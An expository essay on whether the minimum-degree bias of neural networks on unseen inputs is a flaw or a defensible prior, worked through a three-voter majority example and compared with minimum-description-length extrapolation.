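# Whether minimum-degree extrapolation is a flaw or a defensible inductive prior

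## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Minimum-degree extrapolation is a pattern in how certain neural networks respond to kinds of input that were absent from their training data. Many functions can fit the same training data but differ on other inputs. Among these, gradient descent (the standard training method, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps that reduce its error) tends to end near the function that is simplest as a polynomial, roughly the one that multiplies the fewest input variables together. The researchers who first described the pattern suspect that it is wrong for reasoning tasks. One can also see it as a fair way to guess, since any learner has to guess somehow about inputs its data don't cover.

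### Three voters, eight ballots

A committee of three decides by majority. The members' votes are x1, x2 and x3, each +1 for yes or -1 for no. A network has to learn the outcome from past ballots in which voters 1 and 2 never both vote no, so its training data contains only six of the eight possible combinations of votes.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | Occurs in training | Outcome in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
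| +1 | +1 | +1 | yes | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | -1 | yes | +1 |
| +1 | -1 | +1 | yes | +1 |
| +1 | -1 | -1 | yes | -1 |
| -1 | +1 | +1 | yes | +1 |
| -1 | +1 | -1 | yes | -1 |
| -1 | -1 | +1 | no | none (majority would give -1) |
| -1 | -1 | -1 | no | none (majority would give -1) |

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) introduced this example in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*. Their wider concern was logic and arithmetic, where most combinations of symbols are valid inputs and a training set can easily miss whole classes of them. For instance, a network might learn a voting scheme from a polarised group of voters and then have to apply it to an unpolarised one.

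The six ballots make up the *training support*, the set of inputs that can occur in training. The other two form the *unseen region*, the set of inputs that never occur in training but may occur later. An *interpolator* is a function that gives the right output on every input in the training support, regardless of its output elsewhere. Majority is an interpolator. The rule "the motion passes if voter 3 supports it, or if voters 1 and 2 both do" is also an interpolator. It matches all six known outcomes and differs from majority only on (-1, -1, +1).

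More ballots of the same kind would not help to choose between them. The expression (1 - x1)(1 - x2) equals 0 as soon as voter 1 or voter 2 votes yes, so it vanishes on the whole training support, and it equals 4 on both unseen ballots. As Abbe and colleagues point out, one can multiply it by any function Δ, add the product to majority, and get another function that fits the data just as well:

majority(x) + Δ(x)(1 - x1)(1 - x2)

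A suitable Δ can put any two numbers in the two empty cells. Even if outputs must be +1 or -1, four interpolators remain. A million more ballots would not narrow the choice, because they would only repeat the six rows that all four already fit.

Probability theory leads to the same conclusion. Every interpolator predicts the observed outcomes perfectly, so observing them raises the probability of each by the same factor and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The example assumes that nobody removed ballots because of their outcomes; if somebody had, the gap would itself be evidence about the rule. Choosing among the interpolators therefore requires an *inductive prior*, which is a ranking of functions, or a probability over them, that is in place before the data. A statistician may adopt one on purpose, while a network need not represent one, but if the network's architecture and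 training method reliably lead to one interpolator rather than another, the effect is the same as if it had such a ranking.

### Degree and degree profile

The ranking at issue here comes from writing functions as polynomials. Every function of plus/minus-one variables has exactly one polynomial in which no variable appears squared, a theorem that *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) proves after opening with this same three-way majority. (Squares drop out because +1 and -1 both square to 1.) For majority the polynomial is

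majority(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 + x2 + x3 - x1x2x3) / 2

Half the sum of the votes is 3/2 for a unanimous yes and 1/2 for a two-to-one yes. The product term lowers the unanimous result by 1/2 and raises the split one by 1/2, so both equal 1.

The *degree* of a function is the number of variables in the largest product in its polynomial. Majority has degree 3. A function of degree 1 adds up a separate contribution from each voter, while in a function of degree 2 the effect of one vote can depend on one other vote. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) therefore uses degree to measure how non-linear a function is.

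Degree alone is a coarse measure because it depends only on the largest product. Abbe and colleagues therefore rank functions by *degree profile*. They square every coefficient, add up the squares separately for each degree, and list the totals from the highest degree down. Majority has one cubic coefficient of -1/2, no quadratic ones, three linear ones of 1/2 and no constant, so its profile is (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0). They compare two profiles from the left, as in alphabetical order, and the function with the smaller number at the first difference counts as simpler. This means a function with a tiny cubic term counts as more complex than one with enormous quadratic terms and no cubic term.

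A second example from the same paper shows why the finer measure matters. The target is x1x2 + x1x3x4, and x1 is a *frozen bit*, an input variable fixed throughout training, here at +1. Both x1x2 + x3x4 and x2 + x3x4 fit the data and have degree 2, but their profiles are (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) (own calculation), so the function that ignores x1 ranks lower. A lemma in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) establishes that the lowest-ranking interpolator never depends on variables that training held at +1.

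Exactly one interpolator has the lowest degree profile, and it is called the *minimum-degree interpolator*. If two different interpolators tied for the lowest profile, their average would also fit the training data and would have a lower profile than either, because averaging two different lists of coefficients with the same sum of squares always gives a smaller sum of squares. In the three-voter example, the minimum-degree interpolator has degree 2, one less than the degree of majority. The sign of its output follows the earlier rule about voter 3, giving yes on (-1, -1, +1) and no on (-1, -1, -1).

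### The finding and its authors' verdict

Abbe and colleagues presented their result at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, where it won an Outstanding Paper award, and published an extended version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2024. They use the term *minimum-degree bias* for a trained network's tendency to end near the minimum-degree interpolator.

Abbe and colleagues' main proof concerns random-feature models, networks whose hidden units keep their random starting weights while training adjusts only the output weights. If the target depends on only a few of many variables and the activation function (the fixed curve that each hidden unit applies to its weighted input) is suitable, gradient descent from zero output weights approaches the minimum-degree interpolator as the number of inputs and the number of hidden units grow. ReLU, one of the most common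 activation functions, does not meet the suitability condition, and they derive only a weaker form of the bias for it.

The evidence for Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained small encoder-only Transformers, which process the whole input at once, and these too ended near the minimum-degree interpolator. On the majority vote they showed a little *leakage*, meaning that they kept a small share of the higher-degree solution. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac, 2026) describes the case for Transformers at that point as resting on experiments and on much simpler architectures, which seems fair. Theory has since moved in other directions as well. For example, *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) studies functions of non-Boolean inputs.

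The vote of three is a simplified example, small enough to work through by hand. The theorem requires many irrelevant inputs besides the few that matter, and the majority experiment placed the three voters among 40 inputs. Abbe and colleagues also found that the bias can weaken or disappear when there are hardly any irrelevant inputs.

In the conclusion to the extended version, the researchers who discovered the bias call it a form of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits, with simplicity measured by the degree profile. But they add that it "might not be a desirable form of razor for various reasoning tasks". They believe that a preference for symmetry, compositionality (building a function out of reusable parts) or *minimum description length* (the shortest statement of the function in some fixed language) may often suit such tasks better, and they list possible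 ways to correct the bias.

This is a hedged opinion, and it comes with evidence of the bias's drawbacks rather than an argument about which extrapolation is correct. One drawback is that the bias can lose symmetry. Majority treats the three voters alike, but the minimum-degree alternative treats voter 3 differently, and none of the four kinds of network that Abbe and colleagues trained on the vote fully recovered the symmetric function. The bias also makes it hard for a network to extend a rule from short problems to longer ones. But Abbe and colleagues also exploit the bias in a training schedule that moves from simple inputs to complex ones and learns some high-degree functions from fewer examples.

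Calling this extrapolation undesirable is also in tension with the start of the paper, which says that "all bets are off" in the unseen region and that an algorithm can't be expected to do well there without some incentive to do so. If so, a network that extrapolates by low degree has not failed to do anything that could be expected of it. Calling the result undesirable requires a reason to prefer the other answer, and the training data cannot provide one.

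### Picked, simplest, right

Much of the confusion around this subject comes from not distinguishing which function the network learns, which is simplest, and which is right.

Which function a network learns is an empirical question, separate from whether that function is a good choice. We can answer it by training the network and examining its outputs on the unseen region. The answer can change with the architecture, the learning rate or the number of irrelevant inputs.

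Simplicity depends on the measure, so a claim that a network learned "the simple function" is incomplete unless it names one. Besides degree, researchers have studied *sensitivity*, the number of voters on a given ballot who could each reverse the outcome by switching only their own vote. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why Transformers lean toward functions of low sensitivity, with proofs that apply to networks at random initialisation. In the three-voter case, majority has an average sensitivity of 1.5 over the eight ballots, and the rule about voter 3 has 1.25, the lowest of the four interpolators with outputs of +1 or -1 (own calculation). Low degree and low sensitivity favour the same yes-or-no answers here, so those answers alone would not show which bias a network has. Description length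 may rank functions differently from both.

Whether an extrapolation is right depends on something beyond the training data. Abbe and colleagues measure a network's error on the unseen region against a target function that the experimenter chose. This is a good way to find out what a network does, but it becomes misleading when readers take "error" to be a finding about the network's judgement.

*Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes the higher-degree functions that fit the data as "equally plausible", yet calls minimum-degree extrapolation a "failure mode" and the resulting rule wrong. On the majority task with the same missing ballots, its ordinary Transformer scored 60.11 per cent on unseen inputs, averaged over five runs, with a standard deviation of 22.30. If a prediction counts as correct when its sign is correct, a network exactly at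 the minimum-degree interpolator would score 50 per cent, and four runs at 50 with one at 100 would give almost exactly the reported mean and standard deviation (own calculation).

Ma and colleagues then added a mask, designed by hand for the majority task, to the network's attention mechanism, the part that governs which inputs interact. The score rose to 100 per cent. They acknowledge that this result relies on what is "in effect an oracle assumption" that someone already knows which interactions matter.

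If the two missing outcomes had followed the rule about voter 3 instead, the training data would have been identical. The masked network would still have answered by majority, but it would have scored 50 per cent (own calculation), and the mask would have looked like the defect.

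## How to work out the minimum-degree extrapolation

Finding the minimum-degree interpolator takes only algebra, with no network involved. The inputs are the training support, the correct outputs on it and the ranking by degree profile. Similar problems arise outside machine learning. The coding theory paper *An Assmus-Mattson theorem for codes over commutative association schemes* (2016) describes a construction by de Boor and Ron that finds polynomials of the lowest possible degree for interpolating on any finite set of points.

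### The procedure

One starts by writing the training restriction as an equation that holds on the training support and fails everywhere else. For the committee, the equation is

(1 - x1)(1 - x2) = 0

The next step is to write every interpolator as majority plus Δ(x)(1 - x1)(1 - x2) for some function Δ. This is possible because an interpolator can differ from majority only on the unseen ballots, where a suitable Δ can produce any difference. Every choice of Δ also fits the data. Starting from any other interpolator would give the same family, so the calculation uses no information about the committee beyond the six observed outcomes.

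Some gaps are easier to describe with several equations. If x1 and x2 are both frozen at +1, for example, the equations are 1 - x1 = 0 and 1 - x2 = 0, and each expression gets its own multiplier.

The last step is to choose Δ. One expands the whole expression, adds up the squared coefficients at the highest degree, and keeps only the choices of Δ that minimise this total. Among those, one minimises the total at the next degree down, and so on to the constant term. As Abbe and colleagues note, the coefficients depend linearly on the unknowns in Δ, so every stage is a quadratic minimisation, as in least-squares fitting.

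Only one function can survive all the stages, because the average of two tied candidates would rank below both. This follows from an identity that holds for any two coefficients a and b:

((a + b)/2)² = (a² + b²)/2 - ((a - b)/2)²

The last term lowers the average's total at the highest degree where the two candidates differ. The argument works only if the average is an allowed candidate, which it isn't when outputs must be +1 or -1.

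Irrelevant variables do not make the calculation harder. With three voters among 40 variables, about 275 billion inputs are unseen, but the target and the gap depend only on the three voters. Averaging any interpolator over all values of the other 37 variables removes every term that contains one of them and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. The result still fits the data, so the minimum-degree solution for the three variables is also the solution for all 40. Abbe and colleagues use this averaging step in their proof for random-feature models.

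### The three voters

On the unseen ballots x1 and x2 are both -1, so Δ can only depend on x3 there, and a + b·x3 is general enough. Expanding majority plus (a + b·x3)(1 - x1)(1 - x2) gives these coefficients (own calculation):

| Term | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| x1x2x3 | b - 1/2 |
| x1x2 | a |
| x1x3 and x2x3 | -b each |
| x1 and x2 | 1/2 - a each |
| x3 | 1/2 + b |
| constant | a |

Setting b = 1/2 removes the cubic term. The quadratic total is then a² + 1/2, which is smallest at a = 0. Both unknowns now have values, so the lower degrees leave nothing to decide, and the minimum-degree interpolator is

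(x1 + x2 + 2x3 - x1x3 - x2x3) / 2

This function's degree profile is (0, 1/2, 3/2, 0), while majority's is (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0). It ranks lower only because it has no cubic term, even though its squared coefficients add up to 2 and majority's add up to 1.

A shortcut works when the training data lack exactly one combination of some group of variables, as here with x1 and x2. We can solve the restriction for its highest product, x1x2 = x1 + x2 - 1, and substitute this wherever x1x2 appears in the target. Majority's cubic term x1x2x3 becomes x1x3 + x2x3 - x3, and we get the same formula as before. Abbe and colleagues prove that this substitution always yields the minimum-degree interpolator for gaps of this type.

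The formula gives +1 on (-1, -1, +1), where majority gives -1. On (-1, -1, -1) it gives -3, which is not a valid vote outcome.

The -3 arises because the minimum-degree interpolator in effect extrapolates linearly in the number of no votes from voters 1 and 2, and a straight line eventually leaves the range of legal outputs. When both vote yes, changing voter 3 from no to yes changes the outcome by 0. When one of them votes no, it changes the outcome by 2, from -1 to +1. A function without a cubic term has to continue this series in a straight line, so when both vote no, the change must be 4. The outcome averaged over voter 3's two choices also follows a straight line, from 1 to 0 to -1. With two no votes, the outputs must therefore average -1 and differ by 4, so they are +1 if voter 3 votes yes and -3 if voter 3 votes no (own calculation).

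### When outputs must be +1 or -1

If an output has to be a legal vote, only four interpolators remain. The table gives their degree profiles (own calculation).

| Output on (-1, -1, +1) | Output on (-1, -1, -1) | Rule | Degree profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | -1 | yes if voter 3 votes yes, or if voters 1 and 2 both do | (1/16, 3/16, 11/16, 1/16) |
| -1 | -1 | majority | (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0) |
| +1 | +1 | yes if voters 1 and 2 agree, otherwise voter 3 decides | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) |
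| -1 | +1 | majority, but the opposite of voter 3's vote if voters 1 and 2 both vote no | (9/16, 3/16, 3/16, 1/16) |

The function "x3 or (x1 and x2)", which copies voter 3 on both unseen ballots, has the lowest profile. All four functions have degree 3, so degree alone does not separate them. This one wins because its cubic coefficient is smaller, with magnitude 1/4 compared with 1/2 for majority.

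Here the restricted answer has the same sign as the unrestricted one on both unseen ballots, but a later example shows that this isn't always so. The theorem on random-feature models concerns the unrestricted version, because those models can output any real number.

### Three more patterns

Suppose the target is x1x2, which is +1 when two votes agree, and training never includes (-1, -1). As before, x1x2 equals x1 + x2 - 1 on every training combination, so x1 + x2 - 1 is the minimum-degree interpolator. It gives -3 on the missing combination, where the product gives +1. If outputs must be +1 or -1, the only candidates are the product, with profile (1, 0, 0), and logical AND, written (x1 + x2 + x1x2 - 1)/2, with profile (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). The minimum-degree rule selects AND because it has less weight on degree 2 (own calculation). This changes "yes if the two agree" to "yes if both say yes".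 The ordinary Transformer that Ma and colleagues trained on this task gave the wrong sign on the missing combination in all five runs.

*On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* explains that one of the two factors is always 1 in training, so their product always equals x1 + x2 - 1. This holds for other numbers too. For example, 1 × 5 and 1 + 5 - 1 both equal 5. But networks follow this calculation less reliably with other numbers. On inputs of -1, 0 and 1, one of the paper's Transformers ended near a polynomial of degree 4 instead of x1 + x2 - 1.

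The error grows with the number of factors. If the target is a product of k variables and only the combination of all -1s is missing, the interpolator is off by 2 to the power k on that combination (own calculation). For three variables, it outputs 7 where the product is -1. That is a squared error of 64 on an eighth of all inputs, or 8 on average. Abbe and colleagues report an error of 8.14 for their Transformer on a task built around such a three-variable product, which is close to 8 if they averaged over all inputs.

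**A frozen bit.** The target is again x1x2, but x1 is +1 throughout training, so every training input satisfies 1 - x1 = 0. The minimum-degree interpolator is x2. Removing x1 from any term that contains it lowers the term's degree by one without changing its value on the training inputs. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* uses this substitution to prove its lemma on frozen variables. If x1 were frozen at -1 instead, the interpolator would be -x2.

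The outputs are legal this time, but they are wrong on every unseen input, because x1x2 equals -x2 whenever x1 is -1. In general, the mean squared error on the unseen region is four times the sum of the squared coefficients on terms containing the frozen variable. Abbe and colleagues derive this for linear functions, and the same algebra works for other functions (own calculation). For a function with outputs of +1 and -1, that sum is the share of inputs on which flipping the variable would flip the output. For x1x2, the sum is 1 and the error is 4. For a three-member committee whose first member always votes yes in training, the sum is 1/2 and the error is 2. Under the minimum-degree interpolator, a motion before that committee passes if either of the other two members supports it.

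If two variables xi and xj are equal throughout training, the training data satisfy the equation xi - xj = 0. When the target is xi, the data are fit by xi, xj and any weighted average of the two. The sum of the squared weights is smallest when the weights are equal, so the minimum-degree interpolator is (xi + xj)/2. It outputs 0 when the two inputs disagree.

If only legal outputs are allowed, xi and xj tie for the lowest profile (own calculation). Their average would break the tie, but it is no longer an allowed candidate, so the proof of uniqueness fails and the ranking does not determine whether to use xi or xj. If two inputs always take opposite values, the same method replaces xi with (xi - xj)/2.

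### What the patterns have in common

In all these cases, a variable that never varied in training drops out. An interaction drops out only if the training restriction lets a lower-degree term replace it, so x1x3 and x2x3 remain in the three-voter formula. Inputs that always agree in training get equal weight, which matters when the two inputs represent two goals that a system might have learned.

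The minimum-degree interpolator can look very different from the target. In one of Abbe and colleagues' experiments, the target is x0x1 - 1.25x1x2 + 1.5x2x0, and x0x1x2 is always +1 in training. The product of any two variables therefore equals the third, so the minimum-degree interpolator is x2 - 1.25x0 + 1.5x1, which has no interaction terms. On the unseen inputs, x0x1x2 is -1, so the product of any two variables equals minus the third, and the interpolator gives exactly the negative of the target (own calculation).

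The minimum-degree interpolator splits credit equally between xi and xj because it is unique. Swapping the two variables leaves every training example unchanged, so the swapped function still fits the data. Swapping also never changes a degree profile, so the swapped function has the same profile as the original. Only one interpolator has the lowest profile, so the two functions are the same. This holds for any rearrangement of variables that maps the training data onto itself.

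In the committee example, swapping voters 1 and 2 leaves the set of missing ballots unchanged, and the formula treats those two voters alike. Swapping voters 1 and 3 would change which ballots are missing, so voter 3's special role comes from the gap in the data, not from low degree itself. Whether the interpolator agrees with majority also depends on the gap. If the training data contained only unanimous ballots, the minimum-degree interpolator would be (x1 + x2 + x3)/3, and its sign would agree with majority on all eight ballots (own calculation).

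### How large the error can be

Errors are largest when a whole range of inputs is missing from training. Abbe and colleagues study a product of k variables where the training inputs contain at most r entries of -1. They use this as a simple model of training on short problems and testing on longer ones. Multiplying by +1 changes nothing, so the number of -1s represents length.

Suppose the target is the product x1x2x3 of three ±1 variables, and each training input has at most one -1. Any two variables then include at least one +1, so (xi - 1)(xj - 1) = 0 for every pair, and the minimum-degree interpolator is x1 + x2 + x3 - 2. It outputs -3 on inputs with two -1s, where the target is +1, and -5 on the input with three, where the target is -1. The mean squared error over all eight inputs is 8 (own calculation).

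Two ways of getting an output of +1 or -1 also disagree here. Taking the sign of the interpolator gives -1 on all four unseen inputs. Searching only among functions whose outputs are +1 or -1 gives (x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3 - 1)/2, which is +1 when all three variables agree and -1 otherwise. On (-1, -1, -1), the first method therefore gives -1 and the second gives +1 (own calculation). Anyone predicting such two-valued outputs has to state which method they are using.

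For general k and r, the minimum-degree interpolator is

1 + Σ(xi - 1) + Σ(xi - 1)(xj - 1) + ...

where the sums run over all single variables, all pairs and so on, up to groups of r. On an input with s entries of -1, this equals

1 - 2s + 4(s choose 2) - 8(s choose 3) + ...

and stops after the term with (s choose r). If s is at most r, the sum is the complete binomial expansion of (1 - 2) to the power s, which is the correct answer, +1 or -1. If s is larger than r, the series stops too early, and the missing terms that would have cancelled the large ones never arrive.

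The constant term gives a lower bound on the error. Collecting the constants in the formula gives a number of size (k - 1 choose r), while the product itself has no constant term. By Parseval's identity, the mean squared difference between two functions over all inputs equals the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients. The constant term therefore contributes (k - 1 choose r) squared to the error, and the other terms add to it. For 15 variables and at most six entries of -1, the error must exceed 3003 squared, or about 9 million.

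The full loss in that case is about 75 million (own calculation). On inputs with seven entries of -1, one more than in training, the interpolator outputs 127, but the product is -1. With all fifteen entries at -1, it outputs 242,815, and the product is again -1.

These numbers are for the ideal minimum-degree interpolator and were not measured in a network. A network that only partly follows the bias could have a far smaller loss. The numbers also depend much more on the size of the outputs than on how many answers are wrong. The interpolator is positive on every unseen input, while the product is positive whenever the number of -1s is even. If only the sign counted, the function with a loss of 75 million would be right on 43 per cent of the unseen inputs (own calculation), not far below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

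## How to work out the shortest-description extrapolation

Abbe and colleagues suggested minimum description length as one of the alternatives to low degree for reasoning tasks. The first step is still to collect every function that fits the training data. One then ranks the functions by the length of their descriptions. That length depends on the language used, so one has to fix a language before ranking them.

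### Measuring length

Suppose the language has five symbols: x1, x2, x3, AND and OR. If each connective comes before the two things it joins, formulas need no brackets and a reader can always tell where a formula ends. The rule "the motion passes if voter 3 supports it, or if voters 1 and 2 both do" becomes

OR x3 AND x1 x2

This formula has five symbols. Picking one symbol out of five takes log2 5, or about 2.3 bits, so the formula takes about 11.6 bits. The shortest formula for majority is (x1 AND x2) OR (x3 AND (x1 OR x2)). It has five mentions of voters and four connectives, so its nine symbols take about 20.9 bits (own calculation).

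*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows any assignment of description lengths to functions, as long as the sum of 2^(−length) over all functions is at most 1. This is the Kraft condition, and it holds whenever no description is the beginning of another. It makes short descriptions scarce, because at most 2^k functions can have a length of k bits or less. The paper's learner returns the function with the shortest description among those that match the observed data.

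Researchers use the name "minimum description length" for a second procedure too, one that doesn't insist on an exact fit. Jorma Rissanen introduced it in 1978. In the notation of *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), it minimises

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to state a model M and L(D | M) is the number needed to state the data D for someone who already has the model. An outcome to which the model gives probability p costs -log2 p bits, so surprising outcomes are expensive. As Nannen (2010), in *A Short Introduction to Model Selection, Kolmogorov Complexity and Minimum Description Length*, recounts, Rissanen's original criterion charged log √n for each parameter of a model fitted to n data points.

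The two procedures can give different answers on the committee's ballots. The formula "x3", which copies voter 3, takes 2.3 bits and gets five of the six known ballots right. With one ballot of each kind, identifying the exception takes another 2.6 bits, so the two-part total is lower than for any formula that fits exactly. With a thousand ballots spread evenly over the six kinds, the exceptions take about 650 bits, and the exact rule gives a much shorter description (own calculation). Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Shortest Program Interpolation Learning*, warn against confusing the two procedures. The exact version is the right comparison for the minimum-degree interpolator because both must fit every training input.

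### The three voters in three languages

Any formula that fits the six training ballots must name all three voters, because for each voter, two of the ballots differ only in that voter's vote and have different outcomes. The table shows the shortest formula that fits in the AND/OR language and in two extensions, one with an equality gate and one with a majority gate (own calculation).

| Connectives | Shortest fit | Symbols | Symbols for majority | Outcome on (-1, -1, +1) | Outcome on (-1, -1, -1) |
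|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, OR | x3 OR (x1 AND x2) | 5 | 9 | +1 | -1 |
| AND, OR, EQUALS | tie: x3 OR (x1 AND x2); x3 OR (x1 EQUALS x2) | 5 each | 9 | +1 | undecided |
| AND, OR, MAJORITY | MAJORITY(x1, x2, x3) | 4 | 4 | -1 | -1 |

In the first language, the shortest fit is the function that the minimum-degree ranking also selects when outputs must be +1 or -1. It needs three names, whereas majority needs five.

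With the equality gate, a second function, "x3 OR (x1 EQUALS x2)", is equally short, and it outputs +1 on both unseen ballots. The two formulas give different outputs for a unanimous no vote, and we can't choose between them by length.

If we add a majority gate but keep the same ballots and candidate functions, majority takes one gate and three names. The rule about voter 3 still takes two gates and three names, so majority has the shorter description by one symbol and is selected.

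A preference for short descriptions therefore favours functions that are easy to express in the available vocabulary, whether or not they include the intended one. Someone who adds a majority gate because the task is about voting has already supplied much of the answer, as Ma and colleagues did with their hand-designed mask. The ranking can still be useful, because a vocabulary can contain knowledge about a domain, but that knowledge comes from whoever chose the vocabulary.

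### Universal languages

One response is to use a language that can express everything a computer can do. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it or, for a function, computes it. Andrei Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s.

Changing the programming language changes these lengths only to a limited extent. If U and V are two universal languages, meaning that each can run programs written in the other through an interpreter, there is a constant c such that

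|K_U(f) - K_V(f)| ≤ c for every function f

This is the *invariance theorem*. It holds because any program in V becomes a program in U when a V-interpreter written in U is placed in front of it. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on what the program computes, so the constant is the length of the longer of the two interpreters.

The theorem doesn't cover the three formula languages above, because they are not universal. Even with universal languages, it would not settle the committee's case. The descriptions of majority and the other interpolators differ in length by only a few symbols, and an interpreter can easily be longer than that, so two universal languages can rank the four interpolators differently.

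Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* that the constant becomes negligible only as the dataset grows more complex. This helps when comparing how well different codes compress a large dataset, but not when there is a gap in the training support. Adding more ballots leaves the data term at zero for all four interpolators, so the choice depends only on the lengths of the functions, and the constant stays just as large relative to those lengths.

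Solomonoff used program length to define a probability distribution over hypotheses. In the form that Nannen gives, a model m gets a prior weight of 2^(-K(m)), so each extra bit halves the weight. Predictions then come from a weighted mixture of models instead of a single model. If we apply this weighting to the language with an equality gate, the two tied functions get equal weight, and each of the other two interpolators gets at most 1/1296 of that weight. The mixture then gives yes a probability of almost 1 on (-1, -1, +1) and close to 1/2 on (-1, -1, -1) (own calculation). This seems to reflect the uncertainty better than an arbitrary choice between the tied formulas, although it depends just as much on the vocabulary.

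No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. If we look for the shortest program by running all programs in order of length, some shorter ones will still be running when a longer one has produced the right answer, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Researchers who want an actual number therefore limit the running time or use a weaker language. Evaluating a formula built from AND and OR always finishes, so for three voters it is easy to search through all the formulas in order of length.

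### What the shortest exact fit guarantees

For data without noise, learning theory gives a strong guarantee for the shortest exact fit. Manoj and Srebro restate the classical result. If some program h is always right on the source of the data, then a number of examples proportional to the length of h divided by ε is enough for the shortest fitting program to have an expected error of at most ε. Yang and colleagues give a version with explicit constants. With probability at least 1 - δ, the error after n examples is at most

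(length of the target in bits × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

If the target is majority and description length is measured in the five-symbol language, the error after 1,000 ballots is below 1.8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence (own calculation).

This error rate applies only to new ballots from the same source as the training ballots. Once all six kinds have appeared, the learner returns the rule about voter 3. That rule makes no errors on those six kinds, but it disagrees with majority on one of the two kinds that never occurred.

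The proof shows why the guarantee stops there. A function that is wrong on a share ε of the training distribution fits n independent examples with probability (1 - ε)^n, which soon becomes tiny as n grows. Few functions have short descriptions, so there are few wrong ones to rule out. But if all of a function's errors lie in the unseen region, its ε is 0 and no number of training examples will eliminate it. Yang and colleagues point out this limit themselves.

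Manoj and Srebro's own theorems concern a learner that fits every label even though some are wrong. If random noise flips a share L of the labels, the error of the shortest exact fit approaches 2L(1 - L) as the data grow. Noise of 10 per cent therefore gives an error of 18 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best possible predictor. For noise of any kind, if L is instead the error of the best computable predictor, they prove an upper limit of 1 - 2^(-H(L)), where H(L) is the entropy in bits of an event with probability L. When L is 10 per cent, that limit is about 28 per cent (own calculation). They call this overfitting "tempered" because the error is worse than the optimum but still better than guessing.

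The figure of 2L(1 - L) comes from how a short program can memorise noise. Instead of listing every mislabelled input, the program can store the seed of a pseudo-random function that happens to flip exactly the right training answers, which takes less space. On new inputs, this function keeps flipping answers at the rate L. The prediction then disagrees with a noisy label if exactly one of the program and the noise flipped the answer.

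The theorems assume that the same input never appears with two different labels. A noisy version of the committee's data would soon break this assumption, since there are only six kinds of ballot. Manoj and Srebro also note that their construction takes enormously long to run, so the analysis does not extend to the smallest neural network that fits the data.

### Networks chosen by description length

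To apply this to a neural network, one has to encode the network in bits. The usual penalties on network weights measure size instead, with L1 adding up the weights' absolute values and L2 their squares, so both treat small weights as simple. But a small number can contain a lot of information. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, write each weight as a fraction and encode its sign, numerator and denominator. Under their scheme, 1/10 takes 13 bits, while the smaller number 0.02234, or 1117/50,000, takes 57 (own calculation).

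Their test case was the formal language aⁿbⁿ, whose strings are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A network that has learned the rule must count. They built an LSTM, a kind of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, and set its weights by hand so that it counts correctly for any n. They then trained LSTMs of the same size by gradient descent in 3,360 configurations, including L1 and L2 penalties, and selected the one that performed best on validation data.

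The longest training string in the main setting had n = 21, and the tests went up to n = 1,500. The hand-built network scored 100 per cent. The best trained network scored 77.3 per cent and first failed at n = 73, so it extrapolated well beyond its training data without learning an exact counter.

Lan and colleagues then scored the two networks under each objective, where lower is better. By description length, the hand-built network scored about 3,900 and the trained one about 5,900. With an L1 penalty at its weakest setting, the order was reversed, and the hand-built network scored about 250 and the trained one 17. They used description length only to score these networks, not to train them. The right network therefore had the lower description length of the two candidates, but they acknowledge that another network with a still lower score could generalise worse.

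*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) used description length in the search itself, on six formal languages. The networks were recurrent, like LSTMs, but with a free choice of units and connections. Each search began with a population that included a "golden" network that already solved the task. A genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the better-scoring networks, then ran for up to 25,000 generations. The experiment tested whether the search would keep the correct solution or drift away from it under each objective.

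The table gives the results when both architecture and weights could change. Each figure is the percentage by which the loss on test strings exceeded the theoretical optimum.

| Task | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty, size limit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Matched brackets, one kind | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Matched brackets, two kinds | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
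| Nested additions | -0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

The description-length objective came closest to the optimum on every task. When only the weights could change, it still did well on all of them, but the other objectives also came within 0.2 per cent of the optimum on the first two tasks.

Abudy and colleagues write that with description length "perfect solutions are selected over approximations, independently of the optimization algorithm". Both parts of that claim go beyond the evidence. They never combined description length with gradient descent, because small changes in a weight make its encoded length jump, which leaves no useful gradient. Their gradient-descent experiment covered only an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty and no penalty.

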